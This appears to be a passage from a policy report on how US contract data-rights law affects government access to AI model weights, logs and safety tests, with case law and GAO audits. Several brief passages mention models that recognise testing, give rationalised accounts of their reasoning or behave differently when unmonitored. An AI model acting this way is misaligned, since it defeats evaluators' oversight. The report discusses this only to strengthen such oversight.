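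The older clause, DFARS's *252.227-7014 Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), still governs many contracts signed before February 2026. It preserves the government's rights in the unchanged portions of software that a contractor reuses in a later product. This works for ordinary code, where a programmer can identify the lines that were kept, but another round of training may leave hardly any of an AI model's weights unchanged.

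A civilian agency might have an even stronger claim. Evans and Conroy argue that a slight change to delivered software during a civilian contract, including updated parameters, could give the government unlimited rights. That probably goes too far, because FAR's *Subpart 27.4- Rights in Data and Copyrights* makes an exception for minor modifications to restricted software, and Tern would certainly invoke it. But it is hard to say what counts as "minor" for a model. Fine-tuning can change every parameter slightly and leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged, or change a few parameters and remove its safeguards.

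The Navy is unlikely to get the rights to a $500 million model by accident, because Tern's lawyers would see these risks before signing and insist on an adapter, a special licence or commercial terms.

### Training data, code and logs

The base model's training data is the hardest item for the Navy to get. Tern collected it before the contract and does not have to deliver it. Much of it may not count as technical data either, and Evans and Conroy advise defence contractors to consider making that argument to keep valuable datasets from the government. Testers would like to see the training data for several reasons, such as checking whether it includes the questions in a safety test.

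A civilian agency has somewhat better prospects, though it would still have to get a copy of the data. Evans and Conroy say it can obtain the right to use a database internally for any purpose if the contractor merely used it to perform the contract. They also think commercial status protects datasets less than it protects software, because the civilian default rules on databases would probably override a commercial licence.

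The Navy supplied the engine records, so it keeps its rights in the originals. If Tern corrects errors or fills gaps, the Navy gets unlimited rights in those changes. The Navy should also specify the format in which Tern returns the data. Bowne and Holte say that preparing data can take nearly 80% of the time needed to develop an AI system, and they recommend requiring simple machine-readable files.

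Code raises few new questions. The programs that trained the base model are private software. The scripts Tern wrote for fine-tuning are publicly funded, so the Navy has unlimited rights in them, but it gets a copy only if it orders one.

Usage logs may be the most useful records for safety once the model is in service. They can include the questions crews asked, the model's answers, error messages and the reasoning that some models write out before answering. A record of how the software performed is arguably technical data, but a crew's question about spare-parts deliveries probably is not.

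Companies also have reasons to protect logs. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce*, an opinion piece from July 2026, argues that records of a model's intermediate steps reproduce the contractor's prompts and methods, which the contractor can usually protect only as trade secrets. A competitor who got the logs could copy the service. The article responded to a draft of the GSA clause on language models. According to LexBlog's summary, the draft counted logs among the outputs that the government would own.

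Bowne and Holte offer sample terms that would settle much of this in advance. The government owns the system's output. The contractor keeps all data generated under the agreement for three years, or another period the parties choose, and delivers it within a set number of days after an order. They warn that an ordinary FAR contract would need higher-level approval to include these terms. Agencies can include them in other transaction agreements immediately.

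### Evaluation access

The Navy has its strongest rights in the safety report, because its rights in test results it commissions are unlimited no matter who paid for the model. It can publish the report or ask outside scientists to check it. If the report does not meet the contract's requirements, and the contract includes the standard withholding clause, the Navy can hold back up to $2 million until Tern fixes the report.

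The contract should define the results broadly. A report that gives only a percentage of safe answers is hard to check, so the Navy should ask for the prompts, the full responses, the scoring rules and the runs that failed. The report should also say which version of the model Tern tested. Tern may mark parts of the report as restricted because they describe its private safeguards, and the Navy can challenge those markings. Even where it has unlimited rights, the Navy might prefer not to publish details of how to defeat the safeguards.

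The obvious weakness is that Tern is testing its own product. The Navy's rights in the test suite help because it can ask someone else to run the same tests, and it can also use the suite on competing models. But if Tern reuses questions from a private collection it already had, the Navy will have only narrow rights in those questions. Tern can also train its model to do well on the suite because it wrote the questions, so the Navy would need to add some that Tern cannot see, or pay a different company to write some.

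If the Navy had a copy of the weights but only restricted rights in them, an outside laboratory would have to qualify as an independent support contractor to examine them. It could then run and modify the model but not reverse engineer it. Lawyers wrote that ban with conventional programs in mind. Fine-tuning the model to see whether its safeguards can be removed looks like permissible modification. Studying its internal calculations to learn how it reaches an answer looks more like reverse engineering, so a cautious laboratory would want written permission.

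Government purpose rights would make outside testing much easier. The Navy could choose any laboratory that signed the standard nondisclosure agreement, whose terms for such material do not ban reverse engineering. If the weights were technical data under limited rights, the Navy would again need a support contractor, but the definition of limited rights does not ban reverse engineering either. How deeply an outsider may test the model could therefore depend on whether a court considers weights to be software.

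### Models that stay on the company's servers

All of this assumes that the Navy has the weights. In the example, Tern keeps them on its own servers, so the Navy has no copy to give to a support contractor.

Deferred ordering might help if the Navy included the clause for it. The clause covers material first created under the contract, which plausibly includes the fine-tuned weights, since they did not exist beforehand. If Tern used full fine-tuning, the Navy would receive a complete working model, but Tern would argue that the Navy was using a $20 million contract to obtain the product of a $500 million investment. If Tern used an adapter, the Navy would receive the adapter and still need access to the base model.

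Even with a copy of the weights, the agency could not answer every safety question. Crews use the model together with Tern's filters, its standing instructions to the model and any other surrounding software. Testing the weights alone can show what the model is capable of when those protections fail, but testers need to use the whole service to find out whether crews are likely to get dangerous advice in ordinary use.

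For a hosted model, then, the Navy needs contract terms that substitute for delivery. Tern could promise to keep the tested version running for a fixed period, give named testers enough queries, switch off the outer filters for some tests and announce changes before making them. These promises would be obligations to provide a service, not data rights.

The Navy could also send inspectors to Tern's premises, but data-rights law gives companies a reason to resist. Evans and Conroy warn that a contractor can deliver a dataset unintentionally, for instance when the government has unrestricted rights to audit quality or vulnerabilities. Once Tern has delivered the data, the government can exercise rights that it held but could not use before. A company that might have welcomed a security inspection may therefore restrict what inspectors can see or take away. The Navy could reduce this worry by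 agreeing that material its inspectors see for safety testing does not count as delivered.

### Incident reporting

If the model advises a crew to ignore a pressure warning in the eighth month, the crew will probably tell the Navy, which can then ask for the logs. If someone steals the base weights from Tern's servers a week later, nobody in the Navy will know unless Tern tells them, and none of the Navy's licences requires Tern to do so.

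Data rights can still support an investigation that has already begun. The most useful term would stop the company from deleting its records, as Bowne and Holte's three-year retention clause would for a defence contract. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises regulations, civilian contracts that include FAR 52.227-16 require contractors to keep, for three years after final acceptance, additional data that they produced or specifically used in the work, in case the government orders it.

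The Navy should ask for the original logs, not just a summary. The IPWatchdog article points out that a model may recognise when someone is testing it, and that its account of its own reasoning may be a rationalisation produced afterwards. An investigator who had only the model's explanation of the pressure-warning advice could end up with a plausible story that had little to do with the cause.

The Navy could, to some extent, make incident reports a kind of data that Tern has to deliver. It could order an analysis of the model's failures every month, and a separate one within three days of any serious failure. Because the contract would specify these analyses as part of the work, the Navy would have unlimited rights in them. It could then share them with other agencies that use Tern's models, so the reports would help protect those agencies as well as the Navy.

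But the order for the work creates the duty to report, and the licence only determines what the Navy may do with the report. The analyses would also cover only the engine model. If another customer discovered that the base model could write effective malicious code, or if Tern's staff found that it behaved differently when its inputs suggested that nobody was monitoring it, Tern would not have to mention this in a monthly report on engine diagnosis. The Navy would need a separate clause about incidents affecting the base model, including those outside the contract.

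### Safety conditions

Licences restrict the people who receive material, so the Navy and any laboratory that gets Tern's software from it must respect the limits on that software. But Tern keeps all the rights it has not granted, and the government's licences are nonexclusive, so even if the Navy has unlimited rights, Tern can go on selling the same model to others, remove its safeguards or use it to train a more dangerous successor.

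With a copy of the model and broad enough rights, the Navy could at least make its own version safer. It might hire another company to add safeguards or retrain the model to refuse certain requests. It could also threaten to move the work to a competitor if Tern refused to make the changes itself. This would give the Navy influence over the system its crews use, but not over the versions Tern sells to other customers or Tern's next model.

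An agency can also use data rights to influence the developer in two less obvious ways. The first is to trade them, since DoD lets officials accept narrower rights in return for something else. If full fine-tuning might give the Navy government purpose rights in Tern's most valuable asset, Tern should be willing to make concessions to remove that risk. The Navy could accept restricted rights in exchange for independent testing before each major update and prompt notice of security breaches.

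This is probably the best argument that data rights provide leverage over safety, but it works only in a fairly narrow set of cases. The contract must be non-commercial, the publicly and privately funded work must be hard to separate, and the Navy must raise the issue before Tern finds a workaround. An adapter would remove most of the threat at little cost. The Navy would also give up its right to share the weights with outside testers, so it would need specific, enforceable promises in return.

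The second way relies on data the government supplies. When Tern fine-tunes its model on Navy engine records, it is using the Navy's material, so the Navy can set conditions. It could require Tern to store the resulting weights securely, test the model before using it elsewhere and delete both records and weights at the end of the contract. Evans and Conroy report that agencies increasingly restrict how contractors use government data. A Senate draft of the 2025 defence bill would have prohibited contractors from independently developing AI with data DoD provides.

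These conditions cover the developer's own conduct, which the standard licences do not. How far they can go depends on how much the developer wants the data. Tern might accept extensive conditions in exchange for decades of engine records that it cannot get elsewhere. It would be much less willing to accept controls on the entire base model, which it built without those records. Once Tern has trained on the records, it is also difficult to verify that it has stopped benefiting from them.

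### If a grant had paid for the model

Suppose NSF gives a university $20 million to train a smaller engine-fault model from scratch, with the same test suite and safety report. There is no private base model, so no one has to separate public from private work. The grant rule also lets NSF obtain data produced under the award, so it has a better chance of getting a copy than the Navy had.

The university might still argue that the weights are a copyrighted work rather than data. Someone else might argue that the weights have no human author and so can't be copyrighted, in which case NSF would have to rely on its right to data. An award that requires delivery of the weights avoids both arguments.

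For evaluation, this is the strongest of the three cases. NSF could give the weights to an independent laboratory, which could test the model for the government without the university's permission. If the university has already published everything, the laboratory does not need NSF's licence either.

The grant does less for the other two aims. NSF's licence would not require the university to report failures or restrict later models, though NSF could put both duties in the award. The licence also cannot undo publication. Once people have copied the weights, NSF and the university have no practical way to recall them or make everyone keep the safeguards.

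Many university projects would start from an existing model because it is cheaper. If this project had fine-tuned Tern's model, NSF's rights would cover what the university produced under the award, and Tern's licence to the university would govern the rest. NSF would again have to argue over who had rights to which weights.

### If the agency had bought the model as it was

Now suppose Tern sells its base model to the public and the Navy spends $20 million on ordinary subscriptions. The Navy has not paid for any development. If weights are software, it gets the rights in Tern's customary licence, which for a hosted model probably lets it send questions and use the answers.

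If the weights counted as technical data, the Navy would have the right to use them internally and show them to support contractors. But it generally could not make Tern supply them, because a company that keeps its model private does not normally give its weights to the public.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development used an AI tool called SweetREX, powered mainly by Google's Gemini, to review more than a thousand sections of its regulations, and staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with the tool's suggestions. In *FAR from the APA*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue that an agency using AI this way needs to know how the model was trained, because courts may ask whether improper considerations influenced a rule. They think the FAR's Part 12 procedures for commercial purchases are unsuited to compelling disclosure of weights,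 training data or audit logs, and they recommend negotiated contracts under Part 15 for such uses.

They are right about the commercial default, but a vendor with plenty of other customers could refuse the same terms in a Part 15 negotiation. Rule changes seem unlikely to help soon. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that the FAR Council proposed new versions of several parts in September, including Parts 12 and 27. The new Part 12 would reduce requirements for commercial purchases. Comments were due by 19 October, and the council gave no date for final rules.

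The Navy's best option is to pay an independent laboratory to test the model. The laboratory could do this through an ordinary account and write a report under its own contract with the Navy. That contract should specify the tests and give the Navy unlimited rights in the results. Tern would not have to deliver anything. However, the laboratory would have to follow Tern's terms of use, and Tern could close the account if those terms prohibited attempts to defeat its safeguards. The Navy should get Tern's permission for such tests before it commits the $20 million.

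| Aim | Customised model | Grant-funded model | Unmodified commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation access | Strong rights in commissioned test results; outside testing of the weights needs a copy or special access | Strong, especially if the award requires delivery of the weights | Ordinary customer access, plus anything the vendor agrees to |
| Incident reporting | Some access to existing records; reporting needs its own contract term | Access to data produced under the award; reporting needs an award term | Only what the vendor agrees to report |
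| Safety conditions | No direct control, but the agency can trade rights or set terms for data it supplies | Possible through award terms, not through the licence | Only what the agency can negotiate as a buyer |

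## What court rulings show about the limits of data rights

A contractor's markings can discourage an agency from using data in ways its licence allows. If Tern printed "proprietary" across the safety report that the Navy had ordered, the Navy would still have unlimited rights in the report, but a cautious official might not send it to an outside laboratory. The government has a formal procedure for removing such markings, and two important rulings since 2020 concern what contractors may write in them. Other rulings deal with what the government owes when it uses software in ways its licence doesn't allow.

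### How an agency challenges a restriction

The main statute for defence contracts is the U.S. Code's *Validation of Proprietary Data Restrictions*. It requires contractors and subcontractors to be ready to justify, in writing, any limit they place on the government's use or release of technical data. The Defense Department must review these limits within three years of final payment or delivery, whichever is later. If an official doubts one, the dispute goes through four steps:

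1. The department sends the contractor a written challenge.
2. The contractor replies with a justification. It can get more time if it shows why it needs it.
3. The contracting officer has 60 days after receiving the justification to issue a decision or set a date for one. If the contractor never replies, the officer decides anyway.
4. The contractor can appeal as in any other contract dispute. Defence cases often go first to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, an administrative tribunal, and then to the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal contract disputes.

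If the department wins, the restriction ends, and the contractor may have to pay the government's costs if it had no substantial justification for the restriction. If the department loses, it must still obey the restriction, and it must also pay the contractor's costs if it did not bring the challenge in good faith.

The department normally has six years from final payment or delivery, whichever is later, to challenge a contractor's restriction on data. This limit does not apply if the data is already public, the government received it without restriction, or the contractor asserted the restriction fraudulently.

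The department can challenge a restriction only if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the restriction is valid and finds that respecting it would make it impracticable to buy the item competitively later. Wanting an independent laboratory to examine the data for safety testing is not enough. The Navy could probably meet the second requirement for a test suite that it wanted other companies to use in later contracts, but it would have more trouble with a document that mattered only to people studying Tern's model.

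Commercial products get extra protection under the U.S. Code's *Technical data* provisions. The presumption that private money paid for them holds even if the company doesn't respond to a challenge.

The statute covers technical data, and DoD has used a similar contract procedure for software. Whether weights are data or software is uncertain, and the answer therefore affects how an agency would challenge a restriction as well as which licence it has. A parallel statute for civilian agencies, the U.S. Code's *Validation of proprietary data restrictions*, also requires contractors to be ready to justify their restrictions.

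### Boeing and notices to outsiders

Boeing had two contracts to work on a survivability system for the Air Force's F-15 fighters, and both gave the government unlimited rights in the technical data. Boeing marked the data with a notice addressed to people outside the government. According to LexBlog's *Technically Still Yours* (2020), the notice claimed the information as proprietary and barred them from using it without permission from Boeing or the government.

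The Air Force rejected the data because the notice was not among the legends that clause -7013 authorised. The Board agreed, but the Federal Circuit reversed in *The Boeing Company v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2020), holding that the clause's list applies only to markings that restrict the government's rights. Boeing still owned the data, and the judges thought it should at least be able to tell the public so.

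The court left the Board to decide whether Boeing's notice in fact restricted the government, which would make it improper. The Air Force had argued that authorising outside users would be a heavy burden. But the Board had already pointed out that unlimited rights include the right to "authorize others", so giving permission is an ordinary use of the licence.

An agency with unlimited rights can therefore still pass marked material to a testing laboratory, but it should include written authorisation so that the laboratory does not have to interpret the contractor's notice. Similarly, if the Navy posts Tern's safety report online with Tern's notice on every page, it should add a statement that anyone may use the report. Otherwise a university researcher might reasonably think they need Tern's permission.

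The decision depends heavily on how two sentences in the clause fit together, so DoD could probably change the result by rewriting them. The decision also does not help an agency with narrower rights.

### FlightSafety and commercial data

FlightSafety, a subcontractor, supplied new visual displays for the simulators that train crews of the C-5 transport aircraft. The displays were a commercial product developed entirely with private money. The company delivered 21 drawings marked as proprietary. The Air Force objected because it wanted to use the drawings in later competitive purchases.

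The government has unrestricted rights in data needed for operation and maintenance, including data for commercial products like this one. The two sides agreed that three of the drawings were data of this kind, and they settled their dispute over the other 18 by agreeing to treat them as if they were.

In *FlightSafety International Inc. v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2025), the Federal Circuit rejected FlightSafety's argument that the government could challenge a marking on privately funded data only by disputing who had paid for the data. If the government challenges a marking and loses, the marking binds it, so under FlightSafety's theory a company could write on a privately funded drawing that the government had "no rights" in it and make that true. The presumption in favour of commercial products applies to disputes about funding and does not protect a marking that misstates the government's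 licence.

FlightSafety also argued that the government could use maintenance data only for maintenance. The court disagreed, holding that the government's rights depend on the kind of data, regardless of how the government wants to use it. The Air Force could use the drawings to buy from competitors.

The court rejected all three of FlightSafety's markings. "Proprietary" implied that officials had to keep the drawings confidential. "Rights reserved" did not identify which rights. The third marking correctly described the government's rights as unrestricted but cited rules that did not apply to the drawings, which the court thought would only cause confusion. Contractors may still mark commercial data if the markings describe the government's rights accurately.

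For AI, this is most useful when the model is part of a physical product. Suppose an agency buys a commercial drone that uses AI to avoid obstacles, and the operating instructions list the weather in which its sensors fail. The agency has a good argument that operators need this information. If that argument succeeds, the agency could give the instructions to a testing laboratory or publish them. The court did not have to decide how far "necessary for operation" extends, because the parties had settled that question. A company would resist applying the phrase to a full internal safety study.

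The usual limits on sharing outside the government still apply to other commercial technical data, such as a vendor's own test report. But under the clause in FlightSafety's contract, the government was not liable for releasing data the company had failed to mark.

The dispute also lasted about six and a half years. The Air Force first objected in July 2018, made its formal challenge in February 2020 and won in the Federal Circuit in February 2025. Contested markings stay in place until any appeal ends, and few agencies will still be using the same AI model after that long. Agreeing on markings before delivery would be far more useful than having a good legal case afterwards.

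### Bitmanagement and use beyond a licence

The Navy bought 119 licences for a German company's 3D graphics program between 2006 and 2012. It then installed the program on more than 429,000 computers.

Bitmanagement had encouraged wide installation by email. The Navy had promised to use a tracking tool called Flexera, which would limit how many people could run the program at once. But it failed to connect Flexera to the part of the program that ran in a web browser, and Bitmanagement sued for copyright infringement in 2016.

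In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit majority accepted that the emails and other dealings had created an implied licence to make the copies, but held that the Navy had infringed the copyright because its permission depended on the tracking. Judge Pauline Newman thought there was no such licence.

The court distinguished between covenants and conditions in a licence. A *covenant* is a promise, and breaking it normally leads to a claim for breach of contract. A *condition* limits the permission itself, so a user who fails to meet it has no licence for that use. Courts presume that a term is a covenant unless the parties clearly intended a condition. Here, the judges could see no reason why a software company would let a customer make unlimited free copies unless tracking them was a condition. The tracking was supposed to show how many more licences the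 Navy needed to buy.

AI developers could use conditions in much the same way. Tern might allow the Navy to run the weights only while Tern's monitoring software was active. If weights can be copyrighted, a tester who switched the software off, perhaps to see how the model behaved when unobserved, would infringe Tern's copyright. A law firm's note, *Five Lessons to Prevent Government Abuse of Commercial Software Licenses*, advises software companies to write their restrictions as conditions for this reason.

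The same note discusses an earlier dispute involving CiyaSoft, in which licence terms supplied with the software's discs bound the government because they were lawful and met its needs. A ban on safety testing could therefore bind an agency even if it appears only in a vendor's standard terms. Agencies should also be careful with informal permission. A developer's email approving a test might create a licence, particularly if the agency bought the model through a reseller and has no direct contract with the developer, but the email may also set conditions.

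### What the government owes

In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld an award of $154,400 plus compensation for delay. Bitmanagement had asked for about $85.9 million, or $200 for each excess copy. The trial court had based the award on what the two sides would have negotiated just before the infringement began, which it decided was 597 licences for individual users at $200 each and 100 shared licences at $350 each. Most of the copies had never been used, and the company had been in a weak bargaining position because its revenue was falling by about half each year.

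Under the copyright statute that governs these cases, an owner can sue the government only for money, and only in the Court of Federal Claims. The owner cannot use an infringement suit to make the government stop using the work. The Federal Circuit has described the government as taking, in effect, a compulsory licence.

This gives an agency more power than its contract grants. If the Navy had a copy of Tern's weights and urgently needed to run a test its licence did not allow, Tern could demand payment for the copying but could not block the test through a copyright suit. Deliberately exceeding a licence is still a poor way to run a testing programme. These rulings cover only copyright, so a developer whose weights or methods leaked might bring other claims. A leading AI company would also have a much stronger bargaining position than Bitmanagement had, so the hypothetical licence could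 be expensive. The agency would also still need to obtain a copy of the weights.

### 4DD and copies made during testing

The newest ruling, *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026), concerns conduct closer to what an outside AI tester would do. The Defense Department licensed the program TETRA to connect its medical records with those of the Department of Veterans Affairs. The licence covered 64 processor cores for the main component and 50 users for the programming component, and allowed one backup copy.

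A government contractor then adapted and tested the program with a team of about 60 people. It made backups, cloned virtual computers that contained the program and created new copies each time it sent work to the government's test centre. The trial court found that the government had exceeded its licence by 290,334 cores and 171,421 user seats.

4DD sought more than $5 billion. The trial court awarded about $12.7 million, again based on a hypothetical negotiation. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit approved that method but vacated part of the award. It held that the trial judge should not have assumed the negotiators knew the government would later cancel the project, and could not award the higher damages that private defendants pay for wilful infringement. The final amount is uncertain. Mealey's *Software Makers* (2026) reported in September that 4DD had petitioned for a rehearing.

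AI testing creates the same risk. Laboratories run a model on many processors, save modified versions and repeat experiments in parallel, so a licence that limits the number of copies or computers is easy to exceed by accident. A contractor copied TETRA, but the government was the defendant because, in the trial court's view, it had authorised or consented to the contractor's use. An agency that sends weights to a laboratory may therefore have to pay for the laboratory's extra copies. The Navy would do better to negotiate a testing licence that allows any number of temporary copies within a named, secure facility. 4DD had quoted prices for development and testing that were 90% below its prices for live use.

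Keeping records also matters. The government had disabled TETRA's own monitoring for security reasons, so it was responsible for tracking the copies. While the two sides were negotiating payment for the excess copies, an official ordered the deletion of every copy at the test centre. The trial court later imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions for destroyed evidence. Laboratories that receive restricted government material often have to delete it by an agreed date. This is sensible for AI weights, but the laboratories should first record what they copied and how they used it.

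### Disputes that never reach a court

Litigation gives a distorted picture of how data rights work, because companies and agencies sue only when the money or the precedent is worth years of legal fees. Bitmanagement spent more than eight years in court to obtain its $154,400 (Wilson, 2025, *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*). An official who decides not to share a marked safety report, or a laboratory that declines to accept one, leaves no court record.

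Boeing's case suggests that problems with data rights can go unnoticed for years. The company told the judges that it had used proprietary notices on this kind of data since at least 2002 and that no contracting officer had objected. The rule dated from 1995, and neither side could clearly explain why nobody had litigated the question before.

These disputes concerned fighter aircraft, simulators, graphics and medical records, not safety oversight of AI, so applying the rulings to model weights or safety tests requires reasoning by analogy. A court might treat weights differently from drawings or ordinary code, and national security could affect how it viewed an urgent test.

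An AI company's case reached the Federal Circuit in *Percipient.ai v. United States*, but it was about who may sue. Percipient, which sells AI for analysing images and other data, objected to how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was obtaining computer-vision technology, but had not bid for the contract itself. DLA Piper's *En banc Federal Circuit clarifies “interested party” standing in bid protests* (2025) reports that the full court refused to widen the group of companies that can protest. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Declines Review in Percipient.ai* (2026), only actual or prospective bidders can bring these protests, whatever law they think the agency broke. An independent testing group therefore could not use a bid protest to object if it believed an agency had bought an AI system without required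 safety checks.

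## What audits show about how agencies obtain and use data rights

Auditors see many data-rights problems that never reach a court, because they can read an agency's contracts and interview the people who work with those contracts. Most audits of data rights concern weapons maintenance, where the military relies on those rights most. Fewer audits cover AI purchases, but auditors have found some of the same mistakes there.

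### What the Pentagon did not buy with the F-35

When the F-35 fighter programme began more than two decades ago, the Pentagon expected to save money by having contractors do most of the maintenance, so it did not require the main contractor, Lockheed Martin, to hand over the technical data that military mechanics would need to maintain the aircraft themselves. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said this approach created "a perpetual monopoly" and called it "acquisition malpractice", according to Air Force Times' *GAO blasts contractor-led F-35 maintenance as costly, slow* (2023).

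For GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023), auditors visited two repair depots and three bases and surveyed all 15 F-35 installations. Mechanics often lacked even the part numbers they needed to order replacements, because the main contractor kept the numbers in its own database. Of the 14 installations that answered a question about this, three always had to ask a contractor for part numbers, and seven had to do so about half or most of the time. Mechanics said a request for technical guidance could take up to 60 days. During one deployment, a unit had to bring a manufacturer's representative to its ship by helicopter to fix an ejection seat.

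The F-35's software is the closest parallel to AI. Contractors wrote and maintain more than 8 million lines of code for the aircraft. An official told GAO that the programme had wanted for more than five years to take over this work, and that the military had the skills because it already maintained software on other aircraft. But the programme had not acquired the source code. An agency with skilled AI testers but no copy of a model's weights would have much the same problem.

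The military sometimes had rights to data it had not received. In 2022 Lieutenant General Eric Fick, head of the F-35 programme, told a House subcommittee that the government already had the rights to the data it needed to manage spare parts. Getting the data delivered would cost about $500 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants $500M to get data to manage F-35 parts* (2022). Lockheed replied that it provided all the data rights its contracts required. Both statements can be true, because a licence to use data does not include delivery. Lockheed also said that it and its suppliers had submitted their final proposals in July 2021 and were still waiting for an answer nine months later.

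One major subcontractor was reluctant to share its data with the government because it feared that Lockheed would get the data. AI developers could have the same worry when they supply a model through a larger defence company that also builds AI. An agency might get more cooperation if developers could send sensitive test records directly to the government.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. Missing data is one cause, along with spare parts shortages, slow repair depots and corrosion. Air Force officials also partly blamed software delays in new aircraft. Lockheed told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*GAO Report*) that it had put more than $2 billion into speeding up the supply of spare parts. The programme office's recovery plan needs $13.7 billion in extra funding.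 The plan covers some data costs for particular maintenance projects, but GAO found that it does not address the long-standing lack of access to technical data.

In 2014 GAO recommended that the Pentagon work out which F-35 data rights it had, what else it needed and how much that would cost. The F-35 programme released an intellectual property strategy in July 2025, but GAO said in June 2026 that the Pentagon had not fully carried out the recommendation. Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that GAO had made 46 recommendations on maintaining the aircraft since 2014 and that the Pentagon had implemented 14 of them by March 2026.

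### Other weapons programmes

GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) examined five weapons programmes. GAO chose them partly because earlier reports had found data-rights problems in them, so the results do not show how common such problems are. Each programme depended on a single supplier for some of its maintenance.

| Programme | What the military lacked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| F/A-18 fighter | Data rights for radio-frequency cables | Mechanics took cables from grounded aircraft |
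| F-35 fighter | Technical data for corrosion repairs | Repairs waited for a limited number of contractors |
| Littoral Combat Ship | Data rights for parts and repairs | One crane repair waited two and a half weeks for the manufacturer to attend |
| Stryker combat vehicle | Unlimited rights in the base vehicle | The Army signed a support contract without competition for about $534 million over five years |
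| Virginia-class submarine | Data rights for certain components | Manufacturers' schedules determined when repairs happened |

The Stryker figure includes money the Army would have spent on support even under a competitive contract, and GAO did not estimate how much of it resulted from the missing rights.

The same report summarises a Defense Department survey of more than 200 programmes. Half of those that responded said gaps in data or data rights had made it harder to hold competitions or do maintenance in-house. Most could not overcome the barriers they met, and nearly half said the contractor's proposed price was not fair and reasonable. The survey covered only the buyers, and contractors would probably have judged the prices differently.

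Agencies can struggle to check the data that contractors deliver. In the F/A-18 programme, two staff members inspect 5% of the items in each delivery and send the whole delivery back if they find an error. The programme has rejected 80% of deliveries because of improper markings. The Stryker programme received at least 1,274 items under one contract for a new weapon system, and officials weren't sure whether they had reviewed everything contractors had sent. A programme that doesn't record what it bought may pay for the same rights again years later.

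The Air Force built a tool that searches old contracts for this information. The F-15 programme learned from it that the government had full rights to a troublesome part, and the Global Hawk drone programme estimated that the tool had saved it $1.75 million in labour. But individual programmes did not want to pay for a tool that benefited the whole department. By February 2025 only the team that developed it could use it.

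Planning is also weak. The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (2025) examined four of 63 large Air Force programmes, which were not chosen at random. Only one could adequately document how it had decided which data it needed. The other three did not necessarily buy the wrong data, but without adequate records, later staff must guess why a programme bought some items and not others.

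Three of the four programmes had consistently put the rights they planned for into their contracts. The auditors blamed the fourth programme's failure to do so on the lack of mandatory training in intellectual property. GAO had reported in 2021 that the department lacked experts who could put a value on intellectual property, which probably makes it harder to tell whether a contractor's price is reasonable. By September 2025 the department had carried out three of the four recommendations in that report.

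### The right-to-repair bills

Congress has considered giving the military a general right to repair its equipment, so that individual programmes would not have to negotiate one. Both chambers included such provisions in their versions of the fiscal 2026 defence bill. Broadly, contractors would have had to give the military the information and materials it needed for repairs. Negotiators removed the provisions before the bill became law in December 2025.

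Supporters include the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Its *Fact Sheet* argues that contract restrictions prevent service members from diagnosing and fixing equipment in the field, which hurts readiness and raises costs. It also says many contractors are reluctant to give up their large maintenance revenues.

Companies worry about losing valuable designs. F-35 officials told GAO that manufacturers would not pass on proprietary information that could make them less competitive. Asking for more data than the government needs can also raise prices or discourage companies from bidding. Lockheed says the government already has unlimited rights in all the operation and maintenance data it receives for the F-35.

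Much of the disagreement is over what counts as maintenance data. The government has unlimited rights in maintenance data, but not in detailed manufacturing or process data. Officials told GAO that mechanics often need data that fits both descriptions. GAO has asked Congress to clarify how the military and its contractors should treat such data, which would be a narrower change than a general right to repair.

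The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require the Pentagon to report on all the critical technical data rights it needs for the F-35 and what they would cost. The Pentagon would have 18 months after the bill became law to submit the report, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Pentagon List Of Critical F-35 Technical Data Rights*. GAO made a similar recommendation in 2014. Congress was still working on the bill in early December 2026.

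A right to repair could help with AI that the military physically holds, such as a model inside a drone, if the law covered software and gave mechanics enough information to find out why the model failed. It would help much less with a model on a company's servers, where the company makes the repairs and decides when to replace the model.

### Federal purchases of AI

For its 2026 review of AI purchases, GAO examined 13 acquisitions at four agencies and read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. It also interviewed officials, including some at a fifth agency, the Commerce Department. Officials at all five agencies said that establishing data ownership and intellectual property rights was a challenge. GAO chose the acquisitions to cover a range of uses and contract types, so they do not represent federal AI purchasing as a whole. The contracts it read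 also predate the 2025 agreements with leading AI companies.

The clearest example is FEMA's damage assessment tool, whose results the agency could not share with its partners. Before choosing the vendor, FEMA could have asked for permission to share them, a much smaller request than access to the weights.

FEMA staff also found that the model had difficulty distinguishing between types of dwellings, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor about the problems they found but kept no record of what they said, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not have learned how unreliable the tool could be. FEMA decided to keep using the vendor for another 12 months, although officials told GAO in February 2026 that they had retired the tool. Broader data rights would have let FEMA share the damage assessments but would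 not have made staff record the model's weaknesses.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency found data rights difficult despite having more expertise. Its Maven programme uses AI to analyse images and identify potential military targets for people to assess. Lawyers, contracting officers and programme staff held a two-day meeting to decide what rights they needed, but afterwards officials still wanted more training on intellectual property clauses for AI contracts.

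Maven's early contracts also lacked clear requirements, because the Defense Department wanted the technology as quickly as possible. Officials found they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, so they are adding measures of model performance to later contracts. An agency that wants regular safety tests would face the same problem if it signed a contract before deciding what the tests should measure.

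Officials at all five agencies said they had limited access to technical experts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, staff buying AI to help process benefits claims struggled to set criteria for comparing bids. A lawyer can draft a clause giving the agency access to a model's test records, but specifying which records would reveal a dangerous fault takes technical knowledge.

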